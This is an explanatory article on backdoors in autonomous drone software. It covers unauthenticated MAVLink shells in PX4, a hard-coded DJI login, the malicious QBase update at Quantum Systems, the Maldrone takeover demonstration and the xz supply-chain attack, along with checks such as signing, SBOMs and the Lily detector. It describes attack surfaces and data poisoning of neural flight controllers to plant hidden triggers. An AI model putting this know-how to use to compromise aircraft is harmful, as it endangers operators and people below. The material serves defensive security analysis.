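# Software backdoors in autonomous drones: how they are planted, triggered and guarded against

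## What is a drone's autonomy software, and what counts as a backdoor in it?

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies some or all of its mission without a pilot steering it. Instead, software estimates where the aircraft is, decides where to go next and sets the speed of each motor. This software, which runs both on the aircraft and on the ground, is the drone's autonomy stack. Many separate groups write parts of it, and the buyer of a finished drone rarely sees every part.

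A backdoor in a drone's autonomy software is a function that someone has deliberately hidden there, either to gain access or to change what the system does under a condition they choose. The term covers hidden instructions in program code and hidden responses in a trained neural network, which machine learning papers often call Trojans. It can be hard to decide whether an oddity in the software is a backdoor, partly because normal drone software already obeys many inputs without checking where they came from.

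### One mission, from plan to motors

To plan a drone's inspection of a bridge, the operator draws the route on a ground control station, a computer with a planning program such as QGroundControl or Mission Planner. The program turns the route into a list of waypoints with altitudes and actions. The station trusts its map data, its operator and any plugins the operator has installed. ArduPilot's *Security* warns that plugins and scripts can run arbitrary code. (ArduPilot is one of the most widely used open-source autopilots, the software that keeps an aircraft stable and flies it along its waypoints.) The station can also replace the aircraft's firmware and change its flight parameters, and ArduPilot's developers remind users that it "can disarm your vehicle mid-air or force it into terrain".

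The ground station sends the plan as a series of messages in MAVLink, a compact protocol that drones and ground stations use to exchange commands and telemetry. On a drone with cameras and onboard vision, the messages usually go first to a second onboard computer, called a companion computer. PX4's developers, who make the other large open-source autopilot, describe a typical setup in which this computer generally runs Linux, handles computer vision, communicates with the autopilot over a fast serial or network link, and relays traffic from the ground station and the cloud. During the bridge inspection, it might run a neural network that recognises cables and sends the autopilot small course changes. The companion computer relies on its camera images, trained model, Linux libraries and the servers it connects to, and the autopilot relies on the companion computer. A hidden function in the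 companion computer could in principle alter a plan on its way to the autopilot and send the operator telemetry that matches the original.

Inside the autopilot, the state estimator works out position, speed and attitude. According to PX4's architecture documentation, most drivers for the motion sensors sample at 1,000 readings a second and publish the combined result 250 times a second. Both autopilots use an extended Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the motion sensors and then corrects the prediction with other measurements, such as satellite positions. For a single quantity the correction is

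new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

where K, between 0 and 1, is large when the filter considers the measurement reliable and small when it does not. The filter can reject a satellite position that suddenly jumps by a kilometre. A false position that drifts slowly is harder to reject, because each step looks plausible.

The estimate then goes to a position controller, which compares it with the next point on the route and calculates the tilt and thrust needed to get there. Further controllers turn these into forces, and a mixer turns the forces into a command for each motor. None of these parts can check the estimate independently. If the estimate is ten metres too far east, the controllers will fly the drone ten metres west of the bridge, while the estimated position in the log shows it on course.

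PX4 keeps these parts largely unseparated. The modules exchange data through shared memory, and on the flight board they all run in one address space, so no hardware barrier stops one module from overwriting another's data. A backdoor in a minor sensor driver could therefore alter other modules' data. PX4's developers say that adding separate address spaces would take little effort.

The ArduPilot autopilot trusts its inputs by default. Its developers' list of trusted access points includes the sensor buses, the satellite receiver, the pilot's radio, the memory card, the serial ports and the USB socket. This is because a small flight computer cannot run every check by itself, so whoever assembles the drone has to secure the system around it. The developers promise that corrupted or malformed data will not crash the software, and they treat such a crash as a bug. But they generally do not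 count it as a security issue when someone reports that a simulated aircraft crashed after a ground station changed its parameters, because the station is trusted.

This policy leaves an attacker many ways to cause harm even when the code contains no backdoor. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) reconstructs the autopilot's control models and examines how someone could misuse them to cause malicious behaviour with legitimate inputs. A drone that does something harmful on command therefore doesn't necessarily have a backdoor.

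### Trigger, hidden behaviour and intent

A little notation makes the definition more exact. Let *x* stand for everything the software receives or knows at a given moment: messages, the date, its position, camera images, the state of the aircraft. Honest software answers with the command *g(x)*. A backdoored version *f* gives

*f(x)* = *g(x)* when *x* lies outside a set *T*,
*f(x)* = *h(x)* when *x* lies inside *T*.

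The set *T* is the trigger and *h* is the hidden behaviour. The trigger might be a certain message, a date, a place, an object in view or a combination of these. If a backdoor only gives access, the trigger can be a secret password and the hidden behaviour can be granting a login.

An ordinary failsafe also makes a drone behave differently under a special condition. When the battery runs low, for example, the drone abandons its route and lands. For such a function to be a backdoor, somebody must also have added it on purpose and concealed it from the people who rely on the drone.

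"Vulnerability" is a broader term than "backdoor" and covers any flaw that an attacker can use, whether or not someone put it there deliberately. Most vulnerabilities are mistakes. A careful saboteur has good reason to make a backdoor look like a mistake, because a missing check is much easier to pass off as an accident than code that activates on a set date.

Spoofing works without changing the drone or its software. An attacker transmits false satellite signals, the receiver accepts them, and the estimator processes the bad data as designed. ArduPilot's developers recommend a backup method of navigation to guard against this, and since version 1.17, PX4 can pass on spoofing warnings from one make of satellite receiver. An attacker could also combine spoofing with a backdoor, using a particular false position as the trigger.

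A disclosed remote-disable function also falls outside the definition, however drastic its effect. PX4 has a documented command that terminates a flight, and PX4's *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* states that this means a crash. A buyer who knows about the command can restrict it, accept it or choose another drone. A second, secret way for the manufacturer to send the command would be a backdoor, even though the command itself is legitimate.

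Outsiders can usually work out what a function does, and they can often check the manuals to see whether anyone disclosed it. Its purpose is much harder to establish, because the evidence is usually in a company's internal messages and development history. Two vulnerabilities that became public in 2026 show how much outsiders can learn without that evidence.

### CVE-2026-1579: an open command shell in PX4

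*PX4 Autopilot Missing authentication for critical function* (2026) describes CVE-2026-1579, an entry in the public CVE catalogue of software vulnerabilities. ICS-CERT, the US government's team for industrial control systems, published it on 31 March 2026 after a report from Dolev Aviv of the company Cyviation. MAVLink does not require cryptographic authentication by default. Unless the operator turns on message signing, anyone with access to the MAVLink interface can send any message, including one that opens a command shell, a text console for running programs on the autopilot. ICS-CERT rated the vulnerability 9.8 out of 10 on one version of the standard severity scale and 9.3 on a newer one.

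Message signing is the remedy that ICS-CERT points to, and it works with a shared secret. As MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)* sets out, the drone and the ground station both store the same 32-byte key. The sender joins the key to the message, a link number and a timestamp, runs the whole through the hash function SHA-256, and attaches the first 48 bits of the result:

signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + message + link number + timestamp)

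The receiver repeats the calculation and discards the message if the two results differ. A sender who lacks the key and guesses the result at random has a one in 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) chance of being right on each attempt. The timestamp must increase with every message on a link, so an eavesdropper cannot record a valid command and replay it later.

Signing does not stop commands from a backdoor in a machine that holds the key. PX4's developers tell operators to install the same key on every ground station and companion computer that talks to the drone, and the autopilot cannot tell a backdoor's signed commands from the operator's. Signing also leaves messages readable to eavesdroppers, and PX4 accepts a few message types unsigned. Nobody has audited PX4's implementation of signing. ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* exempts USB connections, and a user can also erase the key over USB.

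The open shell (CVE-2026-1579) is a documented insecure default, not a backdoor. If it counted as a backdoor, so would most development tools. The shell gives complete access without authentication, which PX4's developers say is intentional, for development and testing. PX4's *MAVLink Shell* explains how to open the console, and another page of the PX4 documentation recommends it for most debugging. The lack of message signing was also public knowledge. In *Message Signing In PX4*, a thread on the project's public forum, a user called John asked whether the developers meant to add it and pointed out that a proposed change had been waiting since 2021.

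The record lists only one affected version, a build of PX4 1.16.0 for simulation on a desktop computer, although its description concerns the protocol and PX4's guide warns about real vehicles. CISA's *ICSA-26-090-02* (2026), the accompanying advisory from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, reported no known public exploitation at the time.

The shell could still become a backdoor further down the supply chain. PX4's developers leave securing the link to the companies that build drones on their software. One such company, Auterion, puts a password on the shell in the version it intends for production, according to its *Security and Access Control*. If another manufacturer told customers that it had locked the shell but secretly left it open so that its own staff could get in, the shell would be a backdoor, even if the code were identical to the public version.

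### CVE-2026-78251: a shared password in DJI drones

The second case looks more suspicious at first. *DJI Drone FTP Service Allows Unrestricted Storage Consumption of the /blackbox Directory*, which Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL) published on 24 August 2026, describes a file-transfer service on drones from DJI, the Chinese company that leads the world market. The service accepts the same login, which DJI fixed in the software, on all sixteen affected models, including the small DJI Neo with firmware up to version 01.00.0400. Abdelrahman Yousef and Jordan Samhi found the flaw.

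A fixed password that the owner did not choose is the classic form of a backdoor, but the documented effects of this one are limited. Someone who logs in can overwrite files in one folder or fill the drone's storage, which stops it from writing flight records and may prevent later updates. The uploaded files survive a factory reset. CIRCL does not describe any way to steer the aircraft through this service.

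The attacker also needs a USB connection or access to the drone's internal network. But INCIBE's *CVE-2026-78306* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a separate flaw in DJI drones that could let someone within Bluetooth range join that network and possibly issue flight commands.

On this evidence, a leftover maintenance login seems the more likely explanation. The folder's name contains the word "upgrade", which would fit a service for installing updates, and developers often leave fixed passwords in products for convenience. An intelligence service seeking control of these aircraft would presumably have wanted more than the ability to fill a disk. Still, losing the flight records could help someone with something to hide, and nothing in the public record rules out intent. The official category, "use of hard-coded credentials", includes both carelessness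 and sabotage. The severity score doesn't distinguish between them either, because it measures how easily an attacker can use a flaw and how much harm could follow. CVE-2026-78251 scored 9.3 on the newer scale, the same as the PX4 shell.

An outside inspection may not settle such questions, because a clean report gives little assurance about everything inside a drone. In June 2026 DJI announced that the American security firm OnDefend had spent five months attacking two of its drones and had found no problems of medium risk or higher. One of them, the Air 3S, appeared on CIRCL's list of affected models less than three months later. The listing does not show that the testers missed the login, since they may have had different firmware or judged the risk differently.

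### Code that someone could read, and weights that nobody can

PX4's source code is public. DJI's firmware is closed, but a patient analyst can still take apart its machine instructions. A program that misbehaves after a certain date must contain an instruction that checks the date. The program's author can disguise that check or scatter it over several files, and a reviewer may need months to find it, but whoever finds it can explain what it does.

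A neural network offers no such passage. PX4 1.17 introduced an experimental option, for research and bench tests only, to load an externally trained network as a file and let it take the place of the software that controls a multicopter. A basic layer of such a network computes

*y* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

where *x* is the list of inputs, *W* a table of numbers called weights, *b* a list of offsets and σ a simple function that bends the result. The output feeds the next layer. Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training adjusts them until the network gives the desired answers on many examples, and an attacker who adds or alters some of those examples, a method called data poisoning, can train in the response to a trigger along with the legitimate skill. That response is then spread over a large number of weights, many of which may also do honest work such as keeping the aircraft level. A reviewer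 can print every one of them and find no line that mentions a date, a place or an object.

PX4 1.18 is the first release of the autopilot to come with a software bill of materials, a list of the components inside the firmware. A buyer can use such a list to identify which model file a drone carries and which version, but not what the model does when a particular object comes into view. To find that out, someone has to run the model and think to show it that object.

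## Has malicious software been planted in real drone systems?

Malicious software has been planted in real drone systems, at least in the software on the ground. In late October 2026 attackers broke into Quantum Systems, a German maker of military drones, and according to press reports they used its update server to send customers a malicious file. There is no public evidence that the file reached an aircraft or changed how one flew. The best public evidence that malicious software can take over a drone's flight is still a researcher's demonstration on a consumer drone in 2015.

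Outsiders can check some of the cases much more easily than others. In some, the victim has confirmed an attack. In others, a researcher has demonstrated one in public, and a few are known only from press reports.

### The attack on Quantum Systems

Quantum Systems, based in Gilching near Munich, makes the Vector, a reconnaissance drone that the German armed forces (the Bundeswehr) call Falke. It also supplies military customers in Spain and the Netherlands. In Ukraine it has more than 200 staff and three joint ventures, whose products include attack drones. Operators use a ground program called QBase to plan the Vector's missions, monitor its flights and process the data it collects.

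*Хакеры посадили немецкие военные дроны на землю* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, gives a fairly full timeline of the attack. The company detected it in late October, and its investigation found intruders active in the corporate network. It disclosed the attack on 12 November but did not explain how the intruders had got in or what their software did. The Financial Times and Der Spiegel reported that the attackers had reached the server that distributes QBase updates and placed an infected file there. Most later coverage repeats these two reports, so the number of articles about the update server adds little evidence that it was compromised.

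The fake update reached servers belonging to the Bundeswehr and other customers. Nobody has said publicly how many of them installed it, or whether the attackers gained lasting access to any customer's network. The attack could have spread beyond the German army, because surveyors use a version of QBase with a civilian drone, the Trinity Pro. Antipov knew of no reports of infected ground stations among civilian users or in other countries.

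Accounts of the discovery differ slightly. Fadda (2026), in *L'aggiornamento che non doveva arrivare*, writes that an unexpected update made its recipients suspicious. According to *Хакеры взломали производителя дронов для Бундесвера и ВСУ Quantum Systems* (2026), an article in the Russian business daily Коммерсантъ, a check on the customers' servers exposed the file. Both could be true if someone noticed an unannounced update and then had it examined. That would be slightly worrying, since an attacker who waited for a scheduled release might not have raised the same suspicion. It is also unclear whether the file carried a valid digital signature, the usual proof that an update comes from its maker.

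The Bundeswehr stopped using all of Quantum Systems' drones, as Euronews' *Bundeswehr besorgt nach Cyberangriff auf deutsche Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026) reported, and the company missed recent military exercises as a result. The grounding was brief, and on 13 November the company told Reuters that the drones were flying again and that Germany had been the only customer to suspend them. The German defence ministry would not discuss the readiness of its systems, according to *Виробник дронів Quantum Systems зазнав кібератаки на сервер оновлень ПЗ QBase* (2026) in the Ukrainian computing magazine Компьютерное Обозрение.

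Germany's military counter-intelligence service, domestic intelligence service and federal cybersecurity office are looking into the attack, according to 24 Канал's *Німецький виробник дронів для ЗСУ зазнав кібератаки* (2026). The public prosecutor general in Bamberg, whose office houses Bavaria's central cybercrime unit, has opened an inquiry against unknown persons, according to dpa-AFX's *Generalstaatsanwalt ermittelt nach Cyberattacke auf Drohnenfirma Quantum* (2026).

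No one has publicly attributed the attack to a group or a state. Quantum Systems linked it to its own support for Ukraine, and in July 2026 German domestic intelligence had warned of a sharply growing risk of Russian cyberattacks, espionage and sabotage against defence firms working with Kyiv. Russia is the obvious suspect, but the only public evidence against it is that it had a motive.

### Did the attack fail?

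The two descriptions of the attack seem to conflict. The web link to the company's statement contains the words "cyberattack defeated", but Fadda cites the Financial Times for the view that this was one of the few publicly known successful attacks on a Western defence supplier. *Hackers try to plant malware into Ukraine-bound drones* (Udinmwen, 2026), a TechRadar article, has one headline in which the attack "failed" and another in which hackers "slipped malware" into the update.

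Much of the disagreement goes away once the attack is split into steps.

| Step | What the public evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Breaking into the company's network | Quantum Systems confirmed it |
| Placing a malicious file on the QBase update server | The Financial Times and Der Spiegel reported it |
| Delivering the file to customers' servers | Press reports name the Bundeswehr and mention other customers |
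| Getting a customer to install it | Unknown |
| Infecting software on an aircraft | No confirmation |
| Changing a flight | No report of it |

The attackers succeeded at the first step and, if the newspapers are right, at the next two. That is a serious breach for a supplier of military software, even if the defenders then stopped it. The attack failed only if its goal was to damage or control aircraft, and nobody outside the investigation knows the goal. An attacker who wanted mission plans or customers' passwords might have taken them from a few ground computers without anyone noticing. An attacker who wanted to ground German reconnaissance drones succeeded for a while, although the Bundeswehr grounded them itself as a precaution.

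The company's assurance that operators face no risk is similarly limited, because it covers only the fleet after the clean-up. According to Коммерсантъ, a spokesperson said there was *now* no risk in operating the drones, and the Ukrainian accounts also tie the assurance to the measures the company had taken. It leaves open what would have happened to a customer who installed the file in October and flew the next day.

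Malicious code inside the QBase ground program could in principle affect flight, for example by moving a waypoint or showing the operator a false position, but no public evidence shows that this malware was built to do so. As of mid-November, the company had published no technical description of the file and none of the file names or server addresses that defenders use to search their own machines. Antipov also found no entry for it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities.

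The grounding is weak evidence either way, because a cautious military would stop flying whether it had found code that altered flight plans or merely didn't know what the code did. The quick return to service suggests that the Bundeswehr concluded the aircraft were safe to fly, or that it could reinstall the ground software and resume flying.

The file may have been a backdoor. Someone made it deliberately and disguised it as an official update, so this case involved the intent and concealment that the PX4 and DJI vulnerabilities lacked. If the file gave the attackers a way into customers' computers, as much malware of this kind does, it was a backdoor in mission-planning software. It is not known whether it also had a trigger and a hidden behaviour in flight.

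24 Канал reports that since February 2026 a group called GhostShell has posed as a maker of interceptor drones to get into the networks of Ukrainian defence and procurement bodies. Such access could be a first step towards planting malicious software in a drone, though there is no report that the group has done so.

### The virus at Creech Air Force Base

An older case shows that malware can infect computers at a military drone base without anyone targeting the drones. In October 2011, the magazine Wired reported that a virus had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where American crews flew Predator and Reaper drones by remote control. The magazine said the virus recorded keystrokes and kept coming back after technicians removed it.

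The US Air Force confirmed the infection a few days later but called the malware a common credential stealer, a type that collects passwords, and said it was more a nuisance than an operational threat. It had first detected the malware in September, on portable hard drives that staff used to carry information between systems. The infected machines belonged to a ground support system separate from the one pilots used to fly the aircraft, and the pilots had kept control throughout. An official told the Associated Press that criminals commonly used this kind of malware against people who gamble or play games online.

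The Air Force confirmed that malware was present at Creech but said it could not have affected flight because the infected system was separate from the one used to fly the aircraft. Quantum Systems has not published a comparable explanation for QBase, and one would be harder to give because QBase is used to plan missions and control flights. The Creech infection was probably an accident. According to the Air Force, the malware was not written to target drones, so the case is poor evidence about deliberate sabotage, but it is decent evidence that portable drives can carry software between unconnected networks.

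### Maldrone: replacing the program that flies the aircraft

Neither of these cases shows malicious software controlling an aircraft. In January 2015, Indian security researcher Rahul Sasi demonstrated how that could work with Maldrone, a program Sasi presented as the first backdoor for drones. It targeted the Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, a French consumer quadcopter flown from a phone over Wi-Fi.

The AR.Drone ran Linux, and one program handled most of the flying. It read the motion sensors through a serial connection (a simple data link between circuit boards) and set the speed of the motors. Maldrone first stopped this program and took over its connections. It could then intercept every sensor reading before the original program received it. Maldrone also opened a network connection through which the attacker could send it commands. Sasi said that the backdoor survived a reset.

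From that position an attacker can steer the drone with false readings, much as a spoofer does with false satellite signals, without rewriting the control mathematics. Sasi's method would have crashed the drone at low altitude, because the motors stopped when Maldrone killed the original program and the drone fell until the malware restarted them.

A researcher demonstrated this on one model, the AR.Drone. The demonstration shows that software alone can take over a drone's flight once it is running on the aircraft with full privileges. The same should be true of other designs in which a single program has unchecked control of the motors. The demonstration is much weaker evidence of how hard it is to get the software on board, because the AR.Drone's Wi-Fi had no password by default and anyone who joined the network could open a command shell with full access, much like the open shell in PX4.

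Two years earlier, in 2013, the American hacker Samy Kamkar had used the same open Wi-Fi for SkyJack, a drone that searched for other Parrot drones nearby, disconnected their owners and took over the controls. SkyJack was a hijacking tool rather than a backdoor because it left no software on the drones it took over. A drone that accepts only properly signed software would probably have rejected Maldrone, unless the attacker had the signing key.

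### Ukraine's malware-carrying drones

In April 2025 Forbes and other outlets reported that Ukraine had begun to put malware in some of its drones to harm Russian troops who captured and reused them. The reports drew on a video from Russian social media. According to them, some of the malware burned out a USB port, some prevented anyone from loading new software onto the flight controller, and some let Ukrainian forces take over a reused drone or locate its new pilot.

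The idea makes military sense. Both armies collect enemy drones that have crashed or lost their signal. Many are small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers through video goggles. To reuse one, a technician typically connects its flight controller to a laptop by USB and changes the settings. That connection is a good trigger for hidden code, since the drone's original owner can arrange for friendly technicians to avoid setting it off. If the reports are accurate, the more elaborate versions of this code are backdoors, even though their victims had no right to the drones.

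The evidence that malicious software has been planted in real drones is weak. The reports did not include a code sample that outsiders could test, and some of the effects have more ordinary explanations. A modified circuit can burn out a USB port without any malware, and many chips have a standard lock that stops people from reading or replacing their software. Taking over a reused drone or revealing its pilot's position would require something more deliberate, and independent evidence would be most useful for those effects.

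Both sides also had reasons to spread the story. Russian channels would want to warn their technicians even on a suspicion, and Ukraine gains from the rumour even if it is false, because a unit that fears captured drones has to spend time checking them or throw them away. Still, much of the firmware on such drones is open source and builders can change it before installing it, so it would be surprising if nobody had tried. This case stays in the "only reported" class, with a fair chance that at least part of it is true.

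A Russian case from July 2025 is better confirmed and resembles the attack on Quantum Systems. Russian developers distribute modified firmware, called 1001, that adapts DJI's consumer drones for use at the front. The developers said hackers had broken into the servers that distribute it, displayed false messages on operators' terminals and then disabled the terminals, the news site The Record reported. The victims thus confirmed a break-in at the point where drones get their software, which could have given an attacker the chance to plant a backdoor. Disabling the terminals, however, is a simpler form of sabotage.

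### DJI's app and the argument over its update channel

Outsiders abused an update channel at Quantum Systems, but DJI's critics fear that the manufacturer itself, or the Chinese government acting through it, could abuse one that DJI built.

In July 2020 the French security firm Synacktiv published an analysis of DJI GO 4, an Android app for flying many of DJI's consumer drones. The phone serves as the ground control station for these drones, so whoever can replace the app can in principle change what the pilot sees and what commands the aircraft receives. Synacktiv found that the app could update itself without Google Play, the official app store. It checked a DJI server for new versions, and the server could reply with a link to a file, which the app would download and prompt the user to install.

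When the researchers altered the server's response, the app prompted the user to install an unrelated program they had chosen and refused to work until the user did so. The user still had to permit installation from outside the store. A component from the Chinese social network Weibo provided a second way to install programs. Synacktiv also reported that the app kept running in the background after the user closed it, that an earlier version had contained a component that collected identifying numbers from the phone and its SIM card, and that the developers had disguised much of the code to make analysis difficult.

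GRIMM, an American security firm, repeated the work and confirmed the main findings. It also disclosed that a vendor of defence and public-safety technology had initiated the research. The vendor's involvement is a reason to read the framing with some care, but it doesn't weaken the findings GRIMM confirmed.

DJI did not deny that the update channel existed. It said the channel was there to deal with copies of the app that people had hacked to remove safety features such as altitude limits and no-fly zones. When DJI's systems detected such a copy, they required the user to download the official version from the company's website. DJI said future versions would also let users get it from Google Play where available. It disputed the claim that the app could restart itself, and pointed out that there was no evidence that anyone had ever exploited the weaknesses.

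DJI's explanation is plausible. People did modify its apps to get around flight limits, and a hacked copy from another website would not receive updates from the official store. Companies also commonly disguise their code to prevent tampering. But dealing with hacked copies did not require a mechanism that could install any program the server specified, and DJI's promise to use Google Play suggests that it could have chosen a narrower design from the start.

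Researchers have therefore demonstrated the capability, but the malicious intent remains an allegation. Neither firm showed that DJI had sent anyone a harmful program, let alone one that altered a flight.

DJI has answered its critics with audits, some of which it commissioned, but most of them addressed concerns other than planted software. In 2018 it hired Kivu Consulting, a San Francisco firm, to examine what data its drones and the GO 4 app collected and where the data went. Kivu concluded that users could control what they shared. Two years later Synacktiv described the update channel in the same app. Both findings can be true, because an app can handle photographs and flight logs as promised and still be able to install other software.

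In 2020 the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton tested three DJI products for PrecisionHawk, an American drone services company, and found no evidence that they sent data to DJI, China or any other unexpected party. Two of the three were government editions, so the result is less informative about the drones most people fly. OnDefend's 2026 test was more relevant to sabotage because its staff actively attacked the drones.

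These audits are evidence against a crude, constant data leak, and they deserve more weight than they usually get in the debate over US restrictions on DJI. They are much weaker evidence against a backdoor that waits for a trigger, because a tester who records network traffic for a few weeks sees only what the software does in those weeks. An audit also covers only particular versions, and any manufacturer that updates its drones, including Quantum Systems, can change the software afterwards.

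### Has anyone used a backdoored neural network?

As far as public accounts show, none of the cases above involved a neural network trained to misbehave. Maldrone replaced an ordinary program, the GO 4 dispute concerns an app's update function, and the virus at Creech stole passwords. The QBase file is harder to classify because technical details are lacking, but press accounts describe malware in ground software and don't mention a trained model.

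An incident of this kind would also be difficult to recognise. The fake QBase update left its recipients with a file that should not have been there, and investigators can search servers for copies of it. A backdoored model, however, could be the file the recipient was expecting, delivered on schedule by the expected supplier. If it then misread a scene and the drone hit a building, the flight log would show a wrong detection followed by a wrong command, which can also happen with models that have no backdoor. Unless an investigator suspected the model and reproduced the trigger, the crash would probably be recorded as a failure of the vision system.

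## How could a backdoor enter a drone's code, and which checks would catch it?

A backdoor can enter a drone's code at any stage from programming to installation. Someone can write it into the source code, hide it in an outside library that the developers use, insert it while a build machine turns the source into firmware, put it on an update server, or load it onto the drone by hand. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) lists hijacked updates, undermined code signing and compromised open-source code as ways to attack a drone before the customer receives it.

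Each stage has its own check, usually a comparison. A reviewer compares a code change with its stated purpose. Rebuilding a program from its source shows whether the distributed copy matches that source. A signature lets a drone check that a file is the one its maker approved. These checks usually miss a backdoor added at an earlier stage. For example, a signature does little against a backdoor that was already in the file when the maker approved it.

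### The patient contributor

A stranger could propose a change containing a backdoor to an open-source autopilot, or a company's own programmer could add one to its private code. The main check on both is code review, in which someone other than the author reads a change before it becomes part of the program. At ArduPilot, every change must pass hundreds of automated checks and a review by at least one member of the development team. The developers then test the combined code in real flights, and a major release normally spends about three months in beta testing on many kinds of vehicle.

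This process is good at finding mistakes but worse at finding backdoors, because test flights mostly show how the software behaves when the trigger is absent, and reviewers tend to give a trusted colleague the benefit of the doubt. An attacker exploited that kind of trust in XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in many Linux systems. The project had depended for years on one unpaid maintainer, Lasse Collin.

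The programmer Russ Cox reconstructed the attack in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). In October 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan sent the project a harmless patch, followed by useful ones. In spring 2022, people calling themselves Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens began to complain that Collin was too slow and should hand over to a new maintainer. Their email addresses appear nowhere else online, so the attacker probably invented both people. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could change the code directly, and in March 2023 they published their first release.

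Two days after that release, Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests open-source programs with huge numbers of altered inputs. Jia Tan later changed those tests to run without a feature that the backdoor would use. Cox thinks this second change may have been innocent.

The attacker added the backdoor in February 2024, hiding its machine code in compressed files that looked like test data. The attacker put part of the script that extracted this code and built it into the library only in the release archives, the packaged source code that Linux distributions download. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, pointed out that this part was missing from the public repository, where people review changes.

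The attacker's real target was the SSH server, the program that lets administrators log in to a machine remotely. On several Linux distributions, this server loads the xz library indirectly. If a hidden command arrived at the start of a connection, the backdoor let the attacker run programs without logging in.

Andres Freund, who is not a security researcher, found the backdoor because logins had become slow. A failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoored library and 0.3 seconds without it. Freund published the discovery on 29 March 2024, when the backdoored version had reached mostly pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

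The backdoor worked only on x86-64 processors, the kind in most laptops and servers. It would not have worked on the many companion computers that have Arm processors, but it might have worked on a Linux laptop used as a ground control station.

Better code review could have caught some of this, but not easily. Nobody can read a compressed test file the way they read source code, and according to the project's notes, many of these files were made by hand and had no better source. Building from the repository instead of the release archive would have left out the extraction script, and Arch Linux switched to doing that for xz. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) describes another defence, a sandbox that separates the phases of a build. The attack needed material disguised as test files to influence how the library was built, and the separation prevents that.

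Developers can also automate part of the search. Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli (2026), in *Not In My Git Yard*, present Lily, a tool that examines each change to a program in three steps:

1. It runs the new version on a collection of earlier test inputs and records which kinds of request the program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or starting another program.
2. It feeds the new version altered inputs for ten minutes and looks for a combination of requests that did not occur in the first step.
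3. It gives the same input to the old version. If the old version does not behave in the same way, Lily reports a possible backdoor and points to the lines of code involved.

Kokkonis and colleagues tested Lily on 13 popular open-source projects. It detected 90% of backdoored changes and 83% of backdoored releases on average, and raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe changes and 4.3% of safe releases. They conclude that it would probably have stopped three real attacks, on PHP, vsFTPd and ProFTPD. These are good results for ten minutes of testing, but backdoors are so rare that most alarms in practice would be false. A project with 5,000 changes a year would get about ten false alarms a year, and in most years it would have no real backdoor.

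Lily would probably work less well on an autopilot. It assumes that any meaningful backdoor has to make a revealing request to the operating system, which is reasonable for a server, where an attacker typically wants to open a shell or read a file. On a drone, hidden code could add a few metres to the position estimate, and the ordinary flight code would then steer the drone off course without making any unusual request. Ten minutes of altered inputs are also unlikely to reproduce a trigger that needs a particular date, place and flight mode together. And because Lily checks only changes, it misses backdoors that were in the program before Lily was first used on it. For those, Kokkonis and colleagues recommend a longer one-time audit with another tool, Rosa.

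An insider at a drone company could use the same methods as Jia Tan without spending two years earning access. Requiring a second person to approve every change, including changes to build scripts and test files, makes this harder. The check fails if the second person is an accomplice or approves whatever a senior colleague sends.

### Libraries and the list of components

A drone maker with no connection to Jia Tan, the maintainer who planted the xz backdoor, could have installed the compromised library in a routine system update. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used xz.

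The software bill of materials (SBOM) is the check intended for libraries. A tool records every component and version as the software is built, and the maker gives the list to customers. A scanner then matches the entries against public catalogues of known vulnerabilities. When somebody discovers a new vulnerability, the customer can search the list for the affected version. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), having the list reduces the search from weeks to hours.

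These lists can be long. *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that a scan of Apollo, an open-source system for self-driving cars, found 1,532 components, 84 of them with known vulnerabilities. No development team is likely to have read the code of all 1,532.

Outsiders can sometimes make a list even when the manufacturer has not published one. More, Sudhakaran and Carvalho (2026), in *A Multi-Interface Firmware Acquisition and Validation Methodology for Low-Cost Consumer Drones*, copied the contents of the memory chips in three inexpensive drones from the brand Holy Stone. They got usable firmware from two, the HS175D and the HS720. The third, the HS360S, produced mostly blank data, so it says nothing about that model's security. An automated analysis of the HS175D took about seven hours and identified these components:

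| Component | Version | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 4.19.111 | Core of the operating system |
| Buildroot | 2018.02-rc3 | Assembles the Linux system |
| BusyBox | 1.27.2 | Basic system commands |
| dnsmasq | 2.78 | Assigns network addresses |
| hostapd | 2.6 | Runs the drone's Wi-Fi network |
| ffmpeg | 4.1.3 | Encodes camera video |
| glibc | 2.28 | Standard library for other programs |

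The bootloader, the small program that starts the rest of the system, was dated July 2023, so several of these components were already years old when the firmware was put together. The analysis matched them to many known vulnerabilities. Most of the drone's programs also lacked standard protections that make memory errors harder to exploit. With these weaknesses, an attacker might not need a backdoor to get into such a drone.

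An SBOM helps mainly with the clean-up after a backdoor is discovered, and is much less useful before then. On 28 March 2024, the day before Freund's announcement, an SBOM listing xz 5.6.1 would have shown an up-to-date library with no known problems. A day later, the owner could have used the same entry to find the machines that needed fixing.

Some checks focus on borrowed code, although many flaws are in code that a project's own developers wrote. *An Empirical Security Analysis of Open-Source Software Used in Onboard Satellite Systems* (Idan, Cohen Galor and colleagues, 2026) examined software for satellites, which have similar limits on computing power to drones and similarly severe consequences when software fails. The researchers ran a dozen tools over 126 public projects and kept 2,827 possible security problems, of which only 18.6% were in outside libraries. When they checked a sample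 of 360 findings by hand, 22% were false positives.

Those scanners look for mistakes. They may find a backdoor that resembles a mistake, such as a fixed password, but they are not designed to flag a well-written function that does something its users would not want. They also miss many mistakes. Idan and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which combinations of static analysers, which examine source code without running it, failed to detect between 30% and 69% of known vulnerabilities.

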